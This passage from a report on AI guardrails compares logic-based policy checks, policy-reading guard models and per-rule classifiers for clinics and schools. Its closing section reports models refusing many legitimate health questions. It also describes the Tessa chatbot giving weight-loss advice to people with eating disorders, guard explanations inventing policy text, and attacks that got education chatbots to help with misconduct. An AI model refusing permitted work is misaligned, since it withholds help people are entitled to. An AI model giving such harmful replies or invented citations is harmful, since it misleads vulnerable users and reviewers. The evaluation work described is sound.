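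Newer models will probably recover more of what physicians generally want, but they can't infer one clinic's private rule from a prompt that doesn't mention it. Two projects give the generator more information. *ClinAlign* (2026) has physicians revise model-written criteria, distils general principles from the revisions, and uses those principles to write criteria for new questions. *GAPS* (2025) derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, so a doctor can look up the source of each one.

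### Translating a policy into logic

A clinic's written policy may contain the dose rule even if the developer's prompt does not. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS's Automated Reasoning checks turn such a document into rules that software can apply.

The system first splits the document into passages. A language model reads each passage and writes variables and logical rules, and the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example from a staff handbook, which produces this rule:

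if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

When an employee asks a chatbot about parental leave, several language models separately translate the question and the chatbot's answer into these variables. If the employee works full time and has been there for 18 months, the premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18. If the chatbot answers yes, the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver then checks whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules. It does here, so the answer is valid.

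AWS's check labels an answer "invalid" if it contradicts the rules and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on unstated facts. For a satisfiable answer, the solver supplies a scenario for each possibility. If the translations disagree too much, the system reports that the text is ambiguous. The check returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the application has to decide what to do next.

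The solver is most useful when several rules interact. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Pensioners get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the charge with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, in blocks of five, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. Finally, there is a 10% tax. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says she can't afford it.

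Without credits she would pay $35.75, so the answer looks right, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted it. But the solver found that she could get in by buying 15 credits:

- The charge is $37.50 less 25%, plus $10, which comes to $38.125.
- She pays $15 of this with credits that cost her $9, and the other $23.125 in cash.
- Her spending is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax.

### Few wrong approvals, and few approvals

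An and colleagues tested the system on 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 answers that it should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. Each method judged every answer three times. Nobody had corrected the rules that AWS's system extracted from the documents.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved |
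|---|---|---|
| AWS's checks, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| AWS's checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| LLM judge, three verdicts must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| LLM judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |

As a guardrail, AWS's system therefore had a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 85%. It let through very few wrong answers, but a clinic that blocked every answer the system didn't approve would also withhold most of the correct ones.

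An and colleagues emphasise a different measure, soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. With 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, soundness was 99.4%. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report how many right answers the tested check approved. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In this test the product recognised about one in seven correct answers, whereas a buyer might take AWS's claim to mean that it recognises nearly all of them.

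Much of the system's caution comes from requiring the three translations to agree. With one translation, it performed about as well as three LLM judges that had to agree, which suggests that translating into logic causes more errors than the logic itself. As with the solver-checked rules for the mental-health chatbot, the solver's proof is only as reliable as the translation it receives.

An and colleagues argue that a refusal to approve an answer isn't a failure, because the application can use the solver's feedback to revise the answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the same system judged the revised answers, and more than half still weren't approved. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a chat.

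### What people still have to settle

Correcting the extracted rules by hand clearly improved the results in a small case study, which used Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test statements, 44 of them correct. Before the corrections, the system approved 11 of the correct statements and 2 of the 18 others. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct ones and none of the others. The corrections took several person-hours. However, the researchers had used some of the tests while making the corrections, and zero wrong approvals out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

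Some of the problems were in the policy itself. Ryanair's document says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but not whether this applies to those who took the flight anyway, which only the airline can clarify. In another case, the system extracted one rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and another that passengers who were denied boarding get one. The solver reported a contradiction. A human reader would understand that denied boarding is an exception, but the two statements were in different parts of the document and the translation did not connect them.

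AWS has added tools to make this review easier. *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from each rule to the original text, so a nurse or teacher can compare the two without reading formal logic. Since June 2026, customers have also been able to write test questions with the correct results and let the system revise the rules until the rules pass. Experts then spend less time editing rules but have to write tests that cover the cases that matter.

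The rules generated from a long document still take a long time to check. AWS's software produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from 274 pages. At two minutes per rule, reading the rules alone would take 49 hours. The variable descriptions also need care, because the translating models rely on them. AWS warns that if tenureMonths is described only as how long someone has worked, the system may not convert "two years" into 24 months.

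Other researchers have tried to catch translation errors automatically. *NOMOS* (2026) turns policies into checks that an AI agent must pass before it uses a tool. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules. The software keeps the rules that win a majority vote, and ordinary code then repairs or rejects defective ones. For an airline's policy, this process reduced 79 candidate rules to 10, and 37% of the raw extractions had structural defects. An earlier version let the model phrase rules freely and sometimes produced rules that blocked exactly what the policy allowed. Restricting the model to a fixed vocabulary eliminated that error.

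In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A disagreement reveals an error without anyone supplying a correct answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because a model might misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice.

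Policies written mainly as conditions and thresholds suit this approach best. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses it to check confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating rules. The system generates both logical rules and the questions a language model must answer about each document, much like the sixteen questions about each conversation in the clinicians' system.

Many criteria in schools and medicine have no threshold. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the examples "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", which still need a judge to decide whether an answer meets them. Software could turn a school's rule that material must suit the pupil's age into a variable called isAgeAppropriate, and the solver would apply the rule without error. But a language model would have to decide, without guidance from the policy, whether a given story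 about divorce suits a seven-year-old.

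## Can one guard model enforce any policy it is given?

No guard model yet reliably enforces every policy it is given. The best ones apply short lists of plain rules fairly well, including rules that were not in their training data, but they make far more mistakes when a policy is long or has exceptions. A small model trained for a single rule can be more accurate, but an organisation then needs one for every rule. With either approach, someone has to write the policy and label test cases.

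### Reading the policy at the moment of use

A guard trained only on labelled examples, such as the K-12 guard model, is not given the policy behind the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. A guard model can instead receive the written policy along with each text it judges, so an operator can edit the policy without retraining the model.

Suppose a mathematics chatbot writes, "The slope is 2/3, so the line is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0." The same guard model could judge this sentence under either of two policies:

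| Application | Policy | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework tutor for pupils | Never state the final answer to a set problem | Violation | The reply gives the equation the pupil has to find |
| Tool that writes answer keys for teachers | Every solution must end with the final answer | No violation | The reply ends with the equation |

Llama Guard could accept new categories, such as Park and colleagues' education risks, but its developers had trained it on one list of harms. Many of the rules operators need, such as which refunds a chatbot may offer, are not on any such list. Air Canada was held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had wrongly offered. Developers have since trained guard models on thousands of policies so that the models learn to apply rules in general.

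### Training on 40,000 policies

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One. People first wrote about 500 rules, starting from topics such as age appropriateness, medical anatomy and FERPA, the American law on pupils' records. The team used three language models to expand these to 5,000 rules and removed the ambiguous ones. Software then combined the rules into 40,000 policies, most with a few rules but some with more than 80.

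Language models wrote a conversation for each policy, in which a chatbot either followed the rules or broke one. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules more accurately than whole policies. A conversation counted as a violation if the chatbot broke any rule. DynaGuard had to learn to judge the whole policy in one step. Three people checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

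The test set has 543 conversations. People planned each one, and language models helped write them. The policies have a median of ten rules, none of which appeared in training. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | Unseen policies | Six general safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard, 8B, without reasoning | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard, 1.7B | 65.2 | 79.5 |
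| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before guard training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

A guard would get an F1 of 73 if it missed 27% of violations and 27% of its flags were wrong. A school might accept those error rates for notes to a teacher, but probably not for blocking pupils' work. DynaGuard's lead over GPT-4o-mini is also small, and GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2025.

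Llama Guard 3's score probably understates what it can do, because Hoover and colleagues gave it the whole policy as one category called "Policy Violations". Park and colleagues instead gave it a separate definition of each education risk.

DynaGuard's ability to enforce unseen policies comes mostly from training on varied policies. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 26.7 on unseen policies before training, 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data alone, and 75.4 after training on the varied policies alone.

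DynaGuard can reason before it gives a verdict, or give the verdict immediately and explain it on request. The application can pass the explanation to the chatbot and ask for a second attempt. On a test of following precise instructions, such as length limits, this raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small chatbot model, from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guard models did not improve accuracy. DynaGuard is free to download, so a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep patients' messages in the building.

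### OpenAI's policy reader

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. It follows the design of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and texts and rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model applied several policies to each text at once. A text counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger version judged 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures understate how accurately the models judge individual policies. A guard that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right for only 46%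 of texts.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when harms are new or changing, examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed. Many schools have too few examples to train a classifier, so the model may suit them. However, its reasoning can include invented policy text, so a teacher who reads an explanation should check that the rule it cites exists.

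Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that catch nearly all relevant messages, and sends only the messages they flag to Safety Reasoner. Safety reasoning still took up to 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

### Does the guard follow the rules or its habits?

A guard could get many verdicts right without using the policy it is given, by recognising text that most policies forbid. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this by changing the policy and keeping the text the same. Reordering the rules, which doesn't change the right answer, lowered the 8B DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

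Another test removed only the rule that a text broke, which made the text acceptable. DynaGuard switched its verdict to safe just 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a small Qwen model that had no guard training but reasoned before answering. The two models had nearly the same F1 when they received the full policy. Some texts may have broken another, unlabelled rule, but this would have affected both models. A school that deletes a rule could therefore find that its guard still enforces it.

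*SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, whose training is meant to prevent such habits. Its makers take a text, change the rules, and work out the correct label again. For a clinic, such pairs might look like this:

| Reply | Original rule | Label | Changed rule | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a nurse the usual dose of sertraline | Never give a dose | Unsafe | Never give a dose, except to clinical staff | Safe |
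| Tells a patient that sertraline is an antidepressant | Never give a dose | Safe | Never name a prescription medicine | Unsafe |

Other changes leave the label unchanged, so the model cannot learn that a new rule always changes the label. The training data also varies how the rules appear. A policy may list all of them, only a few or a single irrelevant one. The rules may be given in full or in summary, and their titles vary. A model that relied on the position or title of a rule would often be wrong.

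On tests with changed rules, SingGuard's most thorough mode was clearly more accurate than the general model Qwen3-VL-8B (74.2% compared with 64.7%), but about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

Li and colleagues tried a similar remedy in their guard, LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail). They varied the list of rules throughout its training and had it compress its reasoning into ten internal steps instead of writing it out. LPG took 0.7 seconds per text on average, compared with 1.3 for the 8B DynaGuard, which has twice as many parameters, and 8.4 for the Qwen model that reasoned in words. But on a test with reordered and deleted rules, LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard's 71.8%, so its advantage over DynaGuard there is mainly speed.

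### Long policies with exceptions

Real policies often have rules that modify other rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a test of this from 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including academic integrity and specialist advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- **Level 0** has 16 rules on average, and a guard can judge each one separately.
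- **Level 1** adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules.
- **Level 2** has 33 rules of the same kinds, but expresses them in invented concepts that the policy itself defines, so a guard can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

In one Level 1 case, a user wants help with a named person's social-media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance is not legal advice. But the user is under pressure from an editor and a deadline, which triggers an exception that waives this rule and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves.

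The guard has to list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke, about six per conversation. The table shows how often it got the whole list right.

| Guard | Rules judged | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
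| DynaGuard, 8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This scoring is strict. At Level 0, GPT-5.5's list and the correct one differed on only about 10% of the rules that appeared in either. A clinic that only needs to know whether to block a reply can tolerate a list with one rule missing. Some of the reference lists may also be wrong, since language models set the labels by majority vote and experts checked only a sample. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 15% of the Level 0 lists would contain a mistake.

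The share of lists that gpt-oss-safeguard got right fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the policies gained exceptions. Faulty labels cannot explain the drop, because GPT-5.5 got 35.3% of the same lists right. Most of the difficulty was in combining the rules. When the researchers presented each rule separately with its relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard recovered to 42.3%. To get the same improvement, an operator would have to organise the policy this way and pay for about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

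DynaGuard did badly even with single rules. Zhang and colleagues note that many rules in DynaGuard's own benchmark are general instructions, such as a ban on emojis. Its score of 73.1 on that benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how it would handle a detailed safety policy.

Models also misread what the chatbot meant. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one it endorsed. A guard with this fault might flag a history lesson for quoting wartime propaganda. At Level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and overlooked details that ruled it out. Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors. More reasoning already helped GPT-5.5, mostly at Level 2.

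### Reasoning only about the hard rules

Most messages are easy to judge, so a guard that reasons about every rule wastes time. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at Capital One (2026) trained a small guard to decide for each rule whether to reason. During training, they compared the guard's verdicts with and without reasoning. The guard received the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong.

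The table gives results on policies from categories that AdaGuard had not seen in training.

| Guard | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, never reasons | 86.6 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, chooses when to reason | 88.2 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasons | 88.2 | 11.6 s |
| DynaGuard, 8B, without reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 s |
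| Gemma 4, 26B, a general model | 88.8 | 3.9 s |
| WildGuard | 77.5 | 1.4 s |

AdaGuard did as well when it reasoned about roughly a third of the rules as when it reasoned about all of them. Compared with never reasoning, it scored 1.6 points higher but took almost five seconds longer. Reasoning helped mainly on hard rules, where it raised the F1 of earlier versions of the model by 7 to 9 points, while scores on easy rules hardly changed. A clinic might accept the delay for rules about crises and turn reasoning off for the rest.

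More reasoning isn't always better. At high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took about eight times as long as at low effort and was much less accurate.

Google's Gemma 4, which has no special training as a guard, was more accurate than AdaGuard and faster than its adaptive mode. Gemma is much larger, though, and needs more memory. WildGuard's score suggests that the test is fairly easy. It checks for a fixed list of harms, so a guard can apparently get many cases right without using the policy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their test policies came from the same artificial process as the training data, not from working applications.

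### A small guard for each rule

The rival approach is to train a separate small model for each rule, with a larger model writing the examples. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, start from a description of the task and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then does the following:

1. It lists the features that could affect the verdict, such as whether a text addresses one person's condition, and several variations of each.
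2. It picks a variation and a label, and writes a borderline example to fit them.
3. One copy of the model argues for that label before two other copies, which act as judges, for up to two rounds.
4. If both judges accept the label, the example joins the training set. Otherwise, the model rewrites it using their objections, or eventually discards it.

One debate concerned a reply that explained what an adjuvant does in a flu vaccine and was labeled "no health advice". One judge objected that the reply was about health. That judge changed its verdict in the second round, after the others argued that advice has to tell someone what to do.

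Mazza and Levi trained each guard on 1,000 such examples. The table shows their accuracy on test cases labelled by people. The tasks were to detect health advice, detect a chatbot disclosing an employee's location, check that a chatbot responded correctly to a user who kept repeating a message, and check that a research plan followed its instructions.

| Guard | Health advice | Location | Repetition | Plan |
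|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 89% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen 14B, trained | 85% | 85% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen 3B, trained | 79% | 80% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 73% | 87% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 85% | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 75% | 77% | 89% | 87% |

The trained GPT-4.1-nano matched or beat everything else, but often by a small margin. It beat GPT-4.1 on health advice by eight cases out of 200, and on the other three tasks it was at most two points ahead of GPT-5-mini. The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard is more informative, because even the trained 3B model did at least as well as it did on every task.

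These results depended on the debate. When the researchers trained on the examples without checking them, accuracy on human-labelled cases fell from 85% to 58%. It fell to 53% when one model criticised and revised its own examples. An organisation that asks a language model for 1,000 labelled examples and trains on them without checking them may therefore end up with a poor guard.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used a related method for two applications at the bank JPMorgan. It took real, harmless queries from the applications' logs and had a language model write unsafe ones. A guard trained on these queries could learn to spot artificial writing instead of unsafe requests. A second model therefore tried to tell the artificial queries from the real ones and explained the differences it found. A third used those explanations to improve the instructions given to the first.

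The guards had only 1 billion parameters, and the team trained them on a single modest graphics processor. The team used 500 real and 500 artificial queries to train the guard against prompt injection (attempts to override an application's instructions). That guard achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) of 0.92 on 581 human-labelled real queries, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with a written prompt.

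The other guard, trained on 500 queries, had to detect questions outside a chatbot's subject. Its macro F1 was 0.66, against 0.45 for GPT-5.2. Lakara and colleagues present this as a success too, but 154 of the 200 test queries were on topic. A guard that never flagged anything would have been right 77% of the time, slightly more often than the trained guard (76%). Its macro F1 would have been about 0.44, so GPT-5.2 was hardly better than no guard. However, the researchers had another language model write GPT-5.2's prompt, and a prompt written by someone who knew the application might have worked better.

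Small guards should be faster and cheaper to run than large ones that reason. Both papers claim this, but neither gives figures.

### One application or a thousand

| | Guard that reads the policy | Guard trained for one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to start | A written policy | A written rule, 10 to 500 real texts, and 500 to 1,000 training examples |
| To change a rule | Edit the text | Generate new examples and retrain |
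| Time per check | Under a second to over a minute, depending on the model and how much it reasons | Probably short, but not measured |
| Main weakness | Long policies and exceptions | A new model for every rule |

For an organisation with one application, the choice depends mainly on traffic and on how settled the rules are. A clinic launching a chatbot has no logs to train a guard on and will probably revise its rules after the first complaints, so it should start with a guard that takes the policy as input. If the chatbot later handles thousands of messages a day under stable rules, training a few small guards could improve accuracy and speed enough to justify the effort.

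An organisation with a thousand applications and six rules for each could need up to 6,000 trained guards, or fewer if applications share some. BARRED uses several language model calls per training example, or several thousand per guard. If half the rules changed every year, as XCON's did, the organisation would retrain about 3,000 guards a year. Editing policies is much more practical than retraining guards at this scale. The organisation could still train small guards for its busiest applications, or for rules that many applications share, such as the one against giving doses.

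Testing costs much the same either way. As with hand-written checks, labelling enough cases can take far longer than writing the rules.

Artificial test cases are cheaper than human-labelled ones but can make a guard look much more accurate than it will be in use. The trained 3B Qwen guard was right on 95% of the artificial health-advice cases but only 79% of the human-labelled ones. Mazza and Levi describe their method as removing the need for extensive human labelling, but they had people check every artificial test case and label additional cases. Lakara and colleagues tested their guards only on real queries with human labels.

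The people responsible for JPMorgan's applications also had to define what each guard should catch. A language model can draft such a definition, but a clinic has to decide for itself whether explaining a vaccine ingredient counts as health advice. The judges in BARRED settled that question by debate, but a clinic with a more cautious policy might want the opposite answer.

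## What goes wrong when one setting's criteria are used in another?

A check made for one setting can block good answers in another, let harmful ones through, or do both. The two settings may require opposite responses, or they may require the same response but a mistake does far more harm in one of them. Knowing who the user is would help, but a chatbot often can't verify who the user claims to be.

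### One answer under two sets of criteria

Vir and colleagues give their example, that teachers and professionals judge concise code differently, in half a sentence and don't test it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a Python function that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and it replies:

```python
def total(numbers):
    return sum(n * n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The table grades this reply under criteria that a software company and a beginners' class might plausibly use.

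| Setting | Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The result is right | Pass | [2, 3, 4] gives 20 |
| Company | The code is no longer than it needs to be | Pass | One line does all the work |
| Company | It uses built-in functions where they exist | Pass | `sum` replaces a loop |
| Class | The result is right | Pass | [2, 3, 4] gives 20 |
| Class | Looping, selecting and adding each have their own line | Fail | One line does all three |
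| Class | It uses only what pupils have covered | Fail | They have learned loops but not this shorthand |

A version for the class would be longer:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            result = result + n * n
    return result
```

This version passes all three of the class's criteria and fails two of the company's. A developer who ran both lists to be safe would block both versions, because an output has to pass every assertion. Compromising on three lines wouldn't help much either, since that would be too long for the company and too dense for the class.

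The two settings can use the same test for a correct result, and only the other criteria have to change. But a developer can't tell which of those criteria apply from a template that contains only "write a Python function for this task". And if the function is a pupil's homework, a tutor may not want to show either version.

### One score and two thresholds

Settings can also agree on what is harmful but differ in how much risk they should accept. Suppose a guard model gives each reply a probability p of being harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking an acceptable reply (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

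p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a harmful reply is than a wrong block. A clinic might decide that one harmful reply from its patients' chatbot is as bad as 49 wrong blocks, which gives a threshold of 1/50, or 2%. A hospital might use a ratio of 4 for a reference tool that only pharmacists use, since they would notice many bad answers themselves. That gives a threshold of 1/5, or 20%.

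If 100 replies each score 10%, about 10 of them are harmful. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, counting one wrong block as 1.

| Application | Block all 100 | Pass all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' chatbot | 90 | 490 |
| Pharmacists' tool | 90 | 40 |

The clinic should block these replies and the hospital should pass them. Any shared threshold between 2% and 20% would be too lax for the clinic's patients and too strict for the hospital's pharmacists.

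The two settings still need different thresholds when a person can review doubtful replies. Suppose a review is half as bad as a wrong block and the reviewer is always right. The clinic should then send the reviewer every reply that scores between about 1% and 50%, while the hospital should send only those between 12.5% and 50%.

The formula works only if the scores are probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the replies that score 10% are harmful. A score that is accurate in one setting may not be in another. If half of a guard's training examples were harmful, a score of 50% means that the text gives no evidence either way. In a service where 2% of replies are harmful, such a reply has a 2% chance of being harmful. Copying a threshold from another application can therefore be a mistake even if each kind of error is as serious in one as in the other.

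### Ordinary diet advice in the wrong place

In 2023, a chatbot run for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, gave standard weight-loss advice to users who had told it about an eating disorder. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that university researchers built the chatbot, Tessa, as a decision tree with fixed answers and tested it in a clinical trial. They designed Tessa to prevent eating disorders, not to treat them, according to Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023). From February 2022, NEDA offered Tessa to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to people it thought already had one.

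Later in 2022, Cass, the company that ran the software, added a component that could generate new answers. Cass says it kept to its contract, while NEDA says nobody consulted it and that it believed the closed version was still running. In spring 2023, news articles reported that Tessa would replace NEDA's telephone helpline, a claim NEDA disputes. The reports drew many new users. The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) reports that Tessa had 28,000 messages over one holiday weekend, after about 5,000 people had used it in the previous 15 months.

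Alexis Conason, a psychologist testing the chatbot Tessa, told it that she had an eating disorder and hated her body. It recommended counting calories and keeping to a safe daily deficit. In screenshots quoted by Global News, the deficit was 500 to 1,000 calories and the weight loss one to two pounds a week. When Sharon Maxwell, who is in recovery from an eating disorder, mentioned that she had once used skinfold calipers to measure body fat, Tessa suggested where to buy some.

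Much of this advice would be ordinary in a fitness app, and Cass's safeguards did little to stop it. Cass had restricted Tessa to authoritative sources and added disclaimers, including a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. These measures help keep advice accurate, but NEDA needed a different criterion, that Tessa should not encourage users to lose weight at all.

Cass's founder said the new feature had broken its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about 28 of the weekend's 28,000 messages would have led to a bad reply. But this is the company's own figure and an average over all messages. The rate among people who asked about their weight was probably much higher.

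The generated answers may not have been the only problem, although *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* blames only them. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites another exchange in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. It also argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because its makers had described a proprietary algorithm that varied the replies.

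Lyu and colleagues' non-reinforcement check would have blocked the calorie target in Conason's conversation if the model had detected that the conversation was about disordered eating. It would probably have allowed the same target for a visitor who asked about dieting without mentioning an eating disorder. NEDA could have banned numeric targets for everyone because it knew who was likely to visit. A fitness app with the same ban would lose one of its main functions.

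### Does the same reply become less safe for someone else?

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) use an example much like Tessa's in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. A chatbot tells someone who wants to get in shape for a big event to lose at most one to two pounds a week. The researchers consider this advice safe for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

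To measure such differences, they asked three leading models general questions about health and finance. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each profile. The table gives the average ratings for GPT-5's replies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received similar ratings.

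| User | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 3.0 | 3.2 |

A judge without a user profile overrated the replies for vulnerable users by about two points and underrated them for users who could easily cope with a poor suggestion.

To test whether users could solve the problem by describing their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. For the most vulnerable users, the ratings rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what a judge without the profile would have given. The facts that professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and which list the researchers used made no clear difference.

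No human experts checked o3's ratings, and o3 may rate any advice lower after reading about someone's debts or illness. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

There is better evidence that people's own judgements depend on context. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) paired each of 450 harmful-looking requests with a safe context and an unsafe one, and about 21 crowd workers judged each combination. Context affected their judgements (p < 0.0001). The p-value shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure the size of the effect. Some effect was to be expected, since the researchers had chosen the contexts to be safe or unsafe.

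Models followed the workers' judgements fairly well when told the context. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page reports agreement with the majority ranging from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably agree more often. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches for commercial models in safe contexts, where a model that ignores the context refuses people who have a good reason to ask.

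The crowd workers could take each context as true. A guardrail that reads "I am a toxicologist" has no such assurance.

### Students and teachers

Different users can need different checks even within one school. In the EduZone tests, Park and colleagues found that attacks succeeded around 40% of the time in both student and teacher uses of a chatbot, but the main risks differed. When simulated students asked for ideas, personalised help or solutions to problems, attempts at academic misconduct succeeded more than 80% of the time. Teachers' requests were more vulnerable to misinformation, which succeeded about 60% of the time when teachers asked for feedback to send out or for materials adapted to a pupil's level.

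This contrast arises partly because the researchers defined misconduct separately for students and teachers. Even so, a school that looked only at the overall rate might install the same guardrail for everyone. A guardrail tuned to block finished essays would hinder a teacher who wanted a model essay to discuss in class, and it would not catch a wrong date in a worksheet.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. If a history teacher asks for a paragraph containing three factual errors for pupils to find, a strict misinformation check would block it, even though the teacher knows where the errors are. A pupil who asked for a summary and received the same paragraph, however, would learn the errors as facts.

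Park and colleagues also found in a statistical analysis that an attack's success depended far more on the type of risk than on what the user was using the chatbot for. This doesn't mean that a school can ignore the user's role, because they measured how often models served a bad purpose, not how often the same answer would have been right for someone else.

### Refusing legitimate questions

Health-ORSC-Bench, the source of Lyu and colleagues' 500 prompts, is the largest test of whether models refuse acceptable health questions. Zhang and colleagues sent its 31,920 prompts to 30 models with no external guardrail and no instructions about who was asking, so the refusals come from the models' training. The table shows how often some of the models refused the 1,000 hardest prompts.

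| Model | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% |
| Meditron 7B, a medical model | 6.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% |

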